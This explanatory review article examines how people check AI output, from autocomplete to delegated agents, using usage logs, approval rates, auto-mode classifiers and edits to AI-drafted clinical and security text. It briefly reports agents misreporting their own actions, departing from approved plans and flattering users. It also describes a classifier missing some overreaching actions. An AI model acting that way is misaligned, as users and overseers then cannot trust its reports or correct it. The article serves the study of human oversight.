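# How people check AI output as they move from giving commands to delegating tasks

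## What users can check when they command an AI and when they delegate to it

Checking AI output means inspecting what an AI system has written, proposed or done before relying on it. For most of the history of computing, people checked a computer's output as they worked, because with a command interface the user specifies each operation and sees its result before giving the next. Language models changed this gradually, first offering the next few words of a sentence or a line of code, then whole drafts. Many people now use agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act, for example by running code, filling in web forms or sending messages. Delegation means giving an agent a goal and letting it choose and carry out the steps. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI developer Anthropic in which the share of interactions that delegate a task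 rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

Users are still largely responsible for catching mistakes. Chatbot providers advise people to double-check answers, and many agents ask for approval as they work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that the user then has two jobs, getting something done and supervising the system that does it. How well the user can supervise depends first of all on what the user can see.

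### One errand, from direct commands to delegation

Suppose Lena wants to move her dentist appointment from Tuesday to Thursday morning and has to tell her colleague Sam, who will cover for her. The new booking could be for the wrong Thursday, or the old one could stay in the clinic's calendar and cost her a fee. The message could go to the wrong Sam, since her address book lists two, or it could mention a root canal that she would rather keep private.

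With direct commands, Lena does each step herself. She opens the clinic's booking page, cancels the Tuesday appointment, picks a time on Thursday, reads the confirmation and then emails Sam. She can still click on the wrong week, but she sees the date on the page before she writes the email, and she chooses the recipient and every word herself.

When software makes suggestions, users can check what it proposes but may not see the alternatives. As Lena begins her message, the software suggests "I'll be out Thursday afternoon" in grey after the cursor. Her appointment is at ten in the morning. She can easily spot the error because the suggestion is short and right in front of her, and she can accept or reject it with one keystroke. But if the booking page suggests ten o'clock, she may never learn that the clinic also had a slot at eight, before work.

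Users delegate more when they have the AI write a draft for them to edit. Lena types a short instruction and gets four finished sentences. Nothing leaves her computer until she presses send, so she can read the whole text first and delete the mention of the root canal, which the system took from her calendar. A wrong date is harder to catch because the sentence reads just as well, so she has to compare it with the booking. An omission is harder still, because every word on the screen can be correct even though the draft leaves out something Sam needs to know, such as where the keys are.

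In the next arrangement, an agent does the work but stops at permission prompts, where Lena must approve an action before the agent takes it. The agent might ask to cancel Tuesday, book Thursday at ten, or send a message to Sam, and she can refuse any of these in time. But each prompt shows one action without its context. If a prompt displays "Sam" without the address, Lena can't tell which of the two Sams it means. If the agent asks to cancel Tuesday before it has secured Thursday, both requests look reasonable, and the mistake is in their order. The agent may read her calendar without any prompt, even though a mistake about Thursday could begin there. The advantage of this arrangement is its timing. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, cites earlier research in which users preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, because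 one early error can cascade and force a restart.

In a variant of this arrangement, the user reviews one plan instead of separate requests, and accepts, changes or rejects the proposed steps before work begins. Lena would then see the planned order of the steps, though the agent might not follow it. Mittal and colleagues extracted 6,623 failures from Reddit complaints about agents, and 11.5% of these involved an agent departing from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved.

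Finally, Lena can delegate the task and check the result at the end. She writes "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday morning and let Sam know", does something else, and comes back to a message: "Done. You're booked for Thursday at ten, and I've told Sam." The agent could have made any of the mistakes listed above and still sent that message. Her end-of-task review, the inspection of a finished result after the agent has stopped, starts from the agent's own account, which can be false. In 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues extracted, the agent had misreported its own actions; one user found that an agent hadn't changed a file it had reported as updated. Lena may also notice an error too late to stop it, for example if the wrong Sam has already read about her appointment.

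Lena could open the trace, the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that an agent shows the user. Several interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It* said that they skipped such material or gave up on it because it took too much time or there was too much of it. Even a close reading may not reveal a mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, lists the assumptions built into such systems among the obstacles to verification. For example, Lena's agent may have taken "Thursday" to mean this week's. The trace would then show a click on that date, and perhaps no sign that she could have meant a different Thursday.

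In practice, users mix these arrangements. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found oversight at four points: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. A user can also switch from step-by-step approval to delegation with one setting, a standing permission that approves a class of actions, or all actions, in advance so that no prompt appears.

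### Looking, approving, editing and detecting

Most of these arrangements end in something a computer can register, such as a click on "approve" or a changed sentence. It is easy to mistake that act for the check itself. Lena can approve the message to Sam without reading it. She can read it and miss the wrong day. She can change "Hi" to "Hello" and leave the wrong day where it was. Or she can spot the wrong day, discard the draft and telephone Sam, in which case she has caught the error and edited nothing. Four rates keep these acts apart:

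- The review rate is the share of outputs or actions that a person inspects at all.
- The approval rate is the share of requests that users accept, whether or not they read them.
- The edit rate is the share of drafts that users change before use or, in some studies, the share of a draft's text that they change.
- The detection rate is the share of actual errors that a person notices and stops or corrects.

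Only the detection rate has errors in its denominator, so nobody can calculate it without knowing how many errors there were. It has two parts. Let r be the chance that the user looks at the output or action containing an error, and d the chance that the user notices the error after looking. Then

chance that the error is stopped = r × d

If Lena reads half of the messages her agent drafts and spots 60% of the wrong dates in those she reads, she stops 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all the wrong dates. The formula applies only if a person can still fix an error after noticing it, which isn't possible once a message has been sent.

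*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the two factors were far apart. It gave 36 people short Python programming tasks and a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent error, one that produces no failed test, warning or other visible sign. Of the 71 such tasks with usable results, participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory automatic one in 65, so r was about 92%. They repaired the error in only 28. If an error counts as noticed only when the participant also repaired it, d was 28 out of 65, or 43%, and the product is 39%. Had participants made an extra check in all 71 tasks, with the same d, they would have repaired two or three more errors. Many errors went unrepaired because of the kind of check people made. In 23 tasks they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling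 the agent to check its own code.

An approval rate doesn't measure how well a user catches dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, one of them dangerous, and the user rejects three. The approval rate is 97%, the figure that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives for permission prompts in its coding agent. A careful user always rejects the dangerous request, along with two harmless ones that looked doubtful. A user who rejects three at random has the same approval rate but catches the dangerous one 3% of the time.

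The approval rate limits how many dangerous requests a user could have stopped. If ten of the 100 requests were dangerous, a user who rejected three stopped at most three of the ten. But this limit is useful only to someone who knows how many requests were dangerous, and when dangerous requests are rare, a user who rejected only a few requests could still have stopped all the dangerous ones.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) approaches human oversight through signal detection theory, which treats a person's ability to tell bad cases from good ones separately from their readiness to call a case bad. Measuring that ability requires both the share of bad cases the person rejects and the share of good cases they reject. The careful user rejects 100% of bad cases and about 2% of good ones, while the random user rejects 3% of each. An approval rate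 combines the two shares, and because nearly all requests are harmless, it mostly reflects how often the user approves harmless requests.

### Why reliable systems are hard to monitor

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before language models existed. The classic text is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about operators in process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are poorly placed to do this job.

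Part of her argument concerns attention. Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators do not monitor equipment well after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Users can likewise click "approve" without taking in what they are approving.

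Users who delegate a task also know less about it when they check the result. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who only monitors the plant lacks this knowledge when trouble starts, and loses the skill to act on it through lack of practice. Similarly, Lena would know which dates the clinic offered if she had made the booking herself, but after delegating it, she has to find them out before she can judge whether the agent chose well.

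Bainbridge pointed out that companies install an automatic system because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions, which she called an impossible task. That is too strong for Lena's errand, because Lena knows which Sam she meant and what she wants kept private, and a more capable agent does not know these things better than she does. The argument is stronger when the user could not have done the work, as when someone accepts code in a programming language they cannot read.

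The attention problem gets worse as the system improves, partly because errors become rarer. Suppose checking one errand takes Lena a minute. If the agent errs in one errand out of 20, she finds an error about every 20 minutes of checking. If it errs in one out of 1,000, she checks for almost 17 hours per error, and longer if she overlooks some. Each check is less likely to find an error, and she rarely sees what one looks like, so both r and d are likely to fall.

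A user who checks a more reliable agent less often is not necessarily worse off. The share of errands that go wrong unnoticed is the error rate multiplied by (1 − r × d), where r × d is the share of errors she stops. If 5% of errands contain errors and she stops 80% of them, 1% of errands go wrong unnoticed. If only 0.1% contain errors and she stops a tenth of them, 0.09% do. Checking less can therefore be a sensible response to a better system. It is still dangerous when a rare error does great damage, or when a safety case assumes that users catch errors at the old rate.

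Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on two related failings and found both in novices and experts. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems the system did not flag (errors of omission) and to follow wrong advice (errors of commission). Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and working in teams did not protect against it.

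People usually face that competition for attention when they delegate, since they delegate in order to do something else. But this research predates agents, and unlike a plant operator, Lena set the goal herself and usually cares how it turns out. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the older findings still apply and that agents add new burdens, including too many intermediate steps to review and approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to approval requests as the number of requests grows. Testing these claims requires measurements of people using agents.

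### What each kind of evidence can measure

Usage logs cover real work on a large scale. They record approvals, rejections, interruptions and running times, but they do not show whether anyone read what they approved or how many errors there were to find. What can be analysed also depends on the product. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own coding agent, but for software that other companies build on its models, it analyses actions individually and cannot reconstruct how they combine. Activity is also a poor measure of attention. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who repaired a silent error had spent 62% of the task without typing, against 43% for those who missed it. Logs make it hard to distinguish careful reading from a break. Eye tracking and heart-rate measurements did not reliably separate the two groups either.

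Records of edits and reviews give more direct evidence of how people handled the content. Researchers can compare an AI draft with the version a person sent, or see who commented on a pull request (a code change submitted for review before it joins the main code). They can see what changed, but seldom why. If a person sent a draft unchanged, they may have read it and found nothing to fix, or they may not have read it.

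To measure the detection rate, researchers plant errors in the output so that they know how many there are to find. The result holds for the errors they chose. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants repaired between 8% and 75% of silent errors, depending on the task. Participants also know that they are in a study, which may make them look harder than they would at work, or care less about the outcome. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticize much of the experimental work on oversight for relying on artificial verification tasks, and they used interviews to learn what developers do in practice. Twelve of their 17 interviewees worked at the same large technology company.

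Interviews and surveys can reveal reasons and habits that logs don't contain, but they are a poor way to count failures. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind under study, and together the answers covered 14 of the 23 types in the researchers' classification. When participants were shown written scenarios, they recognised all 23 types from experience. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. More fundamentally, people cannot report errors they never noticed, and the failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. Asking users how confident they are does not reliably expose these errors either. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* rated their confidence at four or five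 out of five for 34 of the 43 silent errors they failed to repair.

Multiplying an r taken from logs by a d taken from an experiment can underestimate the share of errors that users stop, because in ordinary use people look mostly where errors are easy to see. Suppose half of all errors are glaring, and users always look at them and notice them. The other half are silent, and users look at one in five and notice one in five of those. Users then stop 52% of all errors. Logs would give an r of 60%, and an experiment in which everybody inspects everything would give a d of 60%, but their product is 36%. The formula is exact only when d is measured on the errors that people chose to look at, and few studies measure both r and d on the same people.

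## What usage logs of coding agents show about approvals and interruptions

Much of the large-scale evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, where agents were first widely adopted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) from software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Staff could not read the transcripts for privacy reasons, so a Claude model classified them by how complex each task was, whether a person was involved and why users had interrupted.

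The study measures Claude Code's work in turns. A turn begins when the agent starts on an instruction and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so users had little time to interrupt most of them. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

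In software built by other companies, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic found these errors when it checked a sample by hand, but Claude was nearly always right when it reported no involvement. A transcript can contain a person's message, for example, because the agent's job is to moderate it.

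### Whether experienced users monitor instead of approving

Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Both trends fit this account, but they are separate averages, so they don't show that the extra interruptions happen in the sessions where users have stopped approving. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five or more a day. These users may have supervised differently from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

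A user who is asked to approve each action can object by refusing, and has no need to interrupt. If refusals did not count as interruptions, part of the increase from 5% to 9% may also come from users making the same objections by interrupting instead of refusing.

Users can interrupt a larger share of turns and still interrupt the agent less often per action if turns get longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that an instruction set off about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert. These figures only illustrate the point, because expertise at a task is different from experience with the tool. But if turns lengthened in the same way as people used Claude Code more, interrupting 5% of five-action turns would mean one interruption per 100 actions, and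 interrupting 9% of 12-action turns would mean one per 133.

The figures from other companies' software give the theory little support. Anthropic sees a similar pattern in them, but the drop from 87% to 67% could also mean that people simply supervised complex work less. Among Anthropic's own employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, but the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have had less to correct.

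*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside comparison, using almost 18,000 sessions from developers who publish their code and chose to log their work with coding agents. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. The rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. It also differed little by how much of the final code the agent had written, ranging from 3.5% to 5.2%. The difference would probably be larger if people watched more closely whenever they handed over more of the work.

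This is only an indirect test, because Baumann and colleagues did not sort interruptions by the user's experience or permission settings. Their developers were early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own project. The data also leave out sessions in which the user gave up on all of the agent's work, and some of those probably ended with an interruption. Even so, the study casts doubt on another form of supervision that Anthropic emphasizes, in which the agent stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, but in *SWE-chat* it asked in only about 3% of turns.

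Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses records from a software-analytics company, rated human involvement as low in 83% of the longest Claude Code turns and in only 9% of short ones. The study ends a turn whenever the user does something, so a turn can become long only if the user stays inactive. The difference therefore doesn't show that people stop supervising long tasks, since a developer who watched the screen for an hour without typing would also count as barely involved.

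### How many turns users correct

People interrupt agents for many reasons besides noticing a mistake. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions for Anthropic, it found that users were most often supplying missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

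Multiplying the interruption rate by the share of corrections gives a rough estimate of how many turns users correct while the agent is working:

experienced users: 9% × 32% ≈ 2.9% of turns

new users: 5% × 32% = 1.6% of turns

The estimate is rough partly because the 32% is an average over all users, and beginners may interrupt for different reasons. The category also mixes corrections of the agent with details the user forgot to give it. The estimate could also be too low, because the published reasons account for only 68% of interruptions. If all the rest were corrections, the figure for experienced users would double to about 5.8%. Even an exact figure would not be a detection rate, because nobody knows how many turns contained errors.

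Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in 45.7% of turns after the agent had responded, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. This was about ten times as often as they interrupted it. A language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with human judges on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. Pushback includes changes of mind, and reports that something is broken usually concern visible faults, so the figure provides little information about silent errors.

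Still, people who push back this often are actively checking the agent's work, mostly by reviewing results and only occasionally by stopping work in progress. Reviewing afterward may be enough for code on a developer's own computer, where they can usually undo a change, but not for sending a message.

### Why users reject plans more often than actions

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had put the approval rate at 93% in March, so refusals fell from 7% to 3% of prompts in under five months. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The rate may also have risen because the agent made fewer questionable requests or because the mix of users who still saw prompts changed. Anthropic gave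 neither the number of prompts nor the period behind either figure.

Users reject plans 13 times as often as single actions, partly because plans cover things they know and care about. In the Anthropic study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A developer can easily see that a plan leaves out a feature she wanted, but she may have no opinion about which command the agent uses to search her files.

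A plan also contains many decisions, and a user who dislikes one of them may reject the whole plan. Suppose a plan contains 16 decisions and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, independently of the others. The chance that she rejects the plan is then

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

So the whole difference could arise even if users thought no harder about each decision in a plan than about a permission prompt.

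Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to revise it. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can approve the plan or choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. Rejecting a plan wastes little work because the agent has not yet edited anything, and a user may reject several versions before approving one. Many users who see plans turned on planning themselves, so they probably want to discuss the work.

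A user may therefore reject a plan because of a preference, even when the agent has made no error. For example, Lena might reject her agent's plan to book the dentist for ten o'clock because she would rather go at eight. The 39% figure is still better evidence of attention than the 97% approval rate, because a user who explains what to change has usually read at least part of the plan.

Baumann and colleagues also found that handing over a plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although such handovers made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. In some of these cases, people may have been rejecting the plan. If so, interruption rates partly reflect preferences that have nothing to do with mistakes.

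### Standing permissions

The approval rate leaves out every action that users have permitted in advance. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of active users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed every command that began with the name of a program such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives. An agent with that permission can write a script that deletes files and run it without asking the user. Nearly all users with a standing rule had therefore given a much broader permission than the rule's wording might suggest.

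Users could also turn off all prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started that way, and 62% of users had at some point either done this or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command.

When a session bypasses prompts, a prompt will almost never lead the user to check a dangerous action before it runs, because only a few especially destructive commands still trigger one. If dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions and nobody changed mode midway, users who checked every prompt perfectly could have stopped only about three quarters of them. Standing rules would lower that limit further. The actual distribution of dangerous actions is unknown. Some developers bypass prompts only inside an isolated environment, where the agent can do less damage, while others may do so on the long, ambitious tasks where mistakes matter most.

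### The change of default in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions (Hall 2026, *PSA*, 9to5Mac). In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, handles most of the approvals that users used to give.

As Anthropic described the system in March, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without review, as do edits inside the project folder and actions the user has allowed with a narrow standing rule. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them before deciding.

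When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. The user gets manual prompts again only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, although the agent may ask for help sooner. In the March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

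Auto mode's effect on safety depends on how the user handled approvals before. Many users had written standing rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, and auto mode restores a check for them by setting those rules aside. Users who read every prompt carefully lose that manual check, and Anthropic acknowledged in March that the change was arguably a step backwards for them. In August, the company defended the new default with an experiment in which most of 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command, and with a comparison of harm in sessions under manual and automatic approval. The independent developer Simon Willison agreed that constant requests to click "OK" would not make people behave safely, but noted that the classifier had also missed some of the dangerous commands.

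On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again for individual and team subscribers. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed it as the starting mode on every plan, and through every cloud provider that offers Claude Code, for people using a recent version of the software in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode, as do runs without a user present. People who had chosen another default can keep it.

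The new default makes earlier logs a poor guide to what users do now. In Anthropic's February study, people started with manual approval and could move away from it as they gained experience. Most new users now see few approval prompts from the start, so they have no habit of manual approval to move away from. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. A user can approve a plan and continue in auto mode with one click, which may be their last decision before seeing the result.

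If people watched more closely to make up for the missing approval prompts, interruptions should rise. Baumann and colleagues found that interruptions stayed relatively stable through September, but their data include only a few weeks of the new default, and many of the developers they studied may have turned off their prompts long before it.

### Data on other companies' agents

OpenAI has published figures on automatic approval in Codex, its coding agent, but not on how often people approve its requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. The other 720 would have required a user's approval under manual settings. A separate reviewing agent approved 713 of them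 and refused seven, and three of the refusals led to a question for the user.

The reviewing agent's 99% approval rate is close to the 97% for Claude Code's users, but a machine gave these approvals, so the rate is not evidence of how attentive people are. Broad standing permissions also appear in the OpenAI data. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python". OpenAI also lets users approve a type of action for a whole session at once.

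Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, now uses an automatic reviewer by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. They do not report what share of requests people approved when the decision was theirs. GitHub, whose Copilot agents also write code, does not appear to have published comparable figures. *SWE-chat* includes sessions with Codex, Cursor and Copilot, but Baumann and colleagues calculated its rates of interruption and pushback from Claude Code sessions alone.

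## What people change in AI-drafted text before they send it

When people send AI-drafted text under their own name, records can show whether they accepted the draft and which words they kept. Many of these records come from hospitals, where AI systems now draft visit notes and replies to patients. Others come from a security team and an online freelance marketplace. People handled the drafts very differently. Health workers in New York rejected about four in five draft replies, while freelancers submitted three quarters of their AI-written cover letters within a minute.

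### Declining a draft

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Software drafted a reply to every message patients sent them through an online portal. Staff could start with the draft, start from scratch or use their usual reply screen. They started with the draft in 19.4% of cases where they saw one, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The share rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its instructions to the model.

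Staff may decline a draft after checking it, and a study of the edits to accepted drafts misses those checks. But they may also decline a draft because they dislike its style, or without reading it. In New York, physicians preferred short, neutral drafts, while support staff were more receptive to warmer ones. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff a reason to skip drafts altogether.

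There is some evidence that doctors read the AI drafts. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians, found that those with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) timed clinicians at a Dutch university hospital. Those who chose a blank reply did so a median of 34 seconds after last opening the message, compared with 53 seconds for those who went on to keep a substantial part of the draft. The drafts were about 50 words long, so 34 seconds was probably enough to read one and reject it, but we can't tell from the logs whether anyone did.

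The Dutch data also show that clinicians often started with a draft but kept little of it. They started with the draft for 58% of 919 replies, but more than a tenth of the wording matched the message they sent in only 43% of those cases, or about a quarter of all replies (227 of 919). Some clinicians may have opened the draft by accident, and others disagreed with it. In one example, the draft advised sending a stool sample three weeks after a norovirus infection, and the doctor changed this to four weeks and explained what would follow if the result was high.

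*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found similarly low use in other early pilots, including 12% in one and 20% in another. In a third, clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no edits. In examples from the study of 122 physicians, doctors kept a draft's pleasantries and changed its substance.

### Taking a draft nearly whole

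Security analysts accepted far more of what the software wrote. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied a university's security operations centre, which monitors its network for intrusions. They built an agent that investigates alerts and drafts the reports analysts file when closing tickets. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026.

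The median report reused 96.7% of the draft text. Analysts filed 35 drafts verbatim, used part of the text in 63 and discarded the text of ten. They usually kept nearly all of a draft or discarded most of it. Of the reports, 59 scored at least 95% for reuse, 28 scored below 75% and 21 fell in between. A report written from scratch still scores about 50%, because it describes the same incident and so repeats the same addresses and machine names.

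These scores overstate how compliant the analysts were. On 34 tickets they deleted the agent's recommended action and filed a report recommending none, yet median reuse on those tickets was still 94.2%, compared with 97.2% where they kept the recommendation. They also changed the agent's verdict on a third of all tickets, an edit that may take only a few words but determines whether anyone acts on the alert.

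Many of these changes drew on local knowledge. The agent marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of connection, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. None of the agent's tools could provide that information.

High reuse can also mean that analysts had done their editing in advance. They could rewrite the agent's standing instructions, including the order of its investigation and the layout of its reports, which left them less to rearrange afterwards. Median reuse was 98.2% on tickets where analysts used their own instructions and 69.8% where they used the original default. The analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

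Banstola and colleagues argue that the analysts remained vigilant, citing one who caught an invented web address in a draft. The draft named the address as suspicious, though it appeared neither in the alert nor in any of the agent's searches. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst discovered the problem by asking where it had come from. This example shows that one analyst checked one claim, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the number of inventions that reached a final report is unknown.

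### Time spent on cover letters

Researchers sometimes use the time people spend on a draft as a proxy for how much they edit it. In April 2023, the marketplace Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a cover letter from a job post and the worker's details. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) measured how long workers took to submit an application after clicking on the tool. Workers submitted over 75% of the letters within a minute and roughly 5% after five minutes or more.

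A worker who submits a letter quickly may still have read it. One AI-assisted letter in the paper is about 145 words long, which takes about 36 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a worker could read it once, fix a word and submit it within a minute. Testing the letter's claim that the proposed method "works on the demo site" would take much longer. A long gap before submission is also ambiguous, because the worker may have been answering the telephone instead of editing.

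Weaker writers spent less time editing AI-written cover letters, though they probably had the most to gain from editing. Cui and colleagues measured how closely each worker had matched cover letters to job posts before the tool arrived. Among workers below the median, 68% spent less than a minute on the average AI-written letter, compared with 51% of those above it.

Workers won jobs more often with the letters they spent longer on. An extra 3.2 minutes went with a rise of 0.29 percentage points in the chance of an offer, against an average of 0.44%. Cui and colleagues warn that the extra time may not have caused the offers, because people may linger over jobs that suit them. Even if it did, a worker would have to spend about 18 hours on extra editing to win one more job:

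3.2 minutes ÷ 0.0029 ≈ 1,100 minutes

For many short freelance jobs, carefully reviewing an AI-drafted application letter is not worth the time, so submitting it almost unread can be sensible when rejection is likely and a mistake would do little harm. A doctor replying to a patient has much stronger reasons to read the draft.

### Emails built from suggestions

People can also review text by choosing among alternatives instead of editing it. *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone app in which users tap a sentence in an incoming email to see possible answers to it. In a pilot, 17 people replied to two simulated emails a day for five days. They composed 30% of their replies entirely from suggestions, without further edits.

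By the usual measure, nobody edited those emails, but participants still had to decide what they wanted to say, even if they typed nothing. For each sentence, the app offered two positive answers, two negative and two neutral, and participants accepted about nine suggestions per email on average. The 126 people in the main experiment, who used a revised version of the app, relied on suggestions similarly. When they answered a sentence they had tapped, they accepted a suggestion 83% of the time.

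Choosing a reply is a weaker check on details. A user who taps "Yes, Thursday works" has considered whether to accept an invitation, but may not have looked at a calendar. Nobody in either study was writing to a real correspondent, so a wrong answer had no consequences, and the results are weak evidence about how people use the assistants in Gmail or Outlook.

### What clinicians change in visit notes

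AI scribes listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and draft a note for the medical record. *Regulating the drafting fiction* found that official guidance treats the note as provisional until a clinician checks and approves it, but often does not define what checking involves.

When clinicians do edit these notes, they mostly change medical content. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. A passage could fall into several categories:

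| What the edit concerned | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and other orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Tone or degree of certainty | 7.2% |

In one medication edit, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg", an obvious correction to the dose of an epilepsy drug. The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so the percentages do not measure how often clinicians edit or how many errors they miss.

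Changes to medical content don't always correct mistakes, either. Jeong, Byun and colleagues, several of whom work for the scribe company Abridge, analysed 30,000 patient encounters for *Actionable Feedback* (2026). They estimate that over 45% of edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input did not support. A doctor might add an observation that nobody said aloud, or something a colleague mentioned after the recording ended. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also gave billing rules and legal risk as reasons for editing.

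*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) mainly found that clinicians add hedges more often than they remove them. A doctor may change "due to" to "likely due to" because she has not yet confirmed a diagnosis. Legal risk may also help explain the pattern. Security analysts tended to do the opposite, deleting the agent's expressions of uncertainty on 26 of the 108 tickets.

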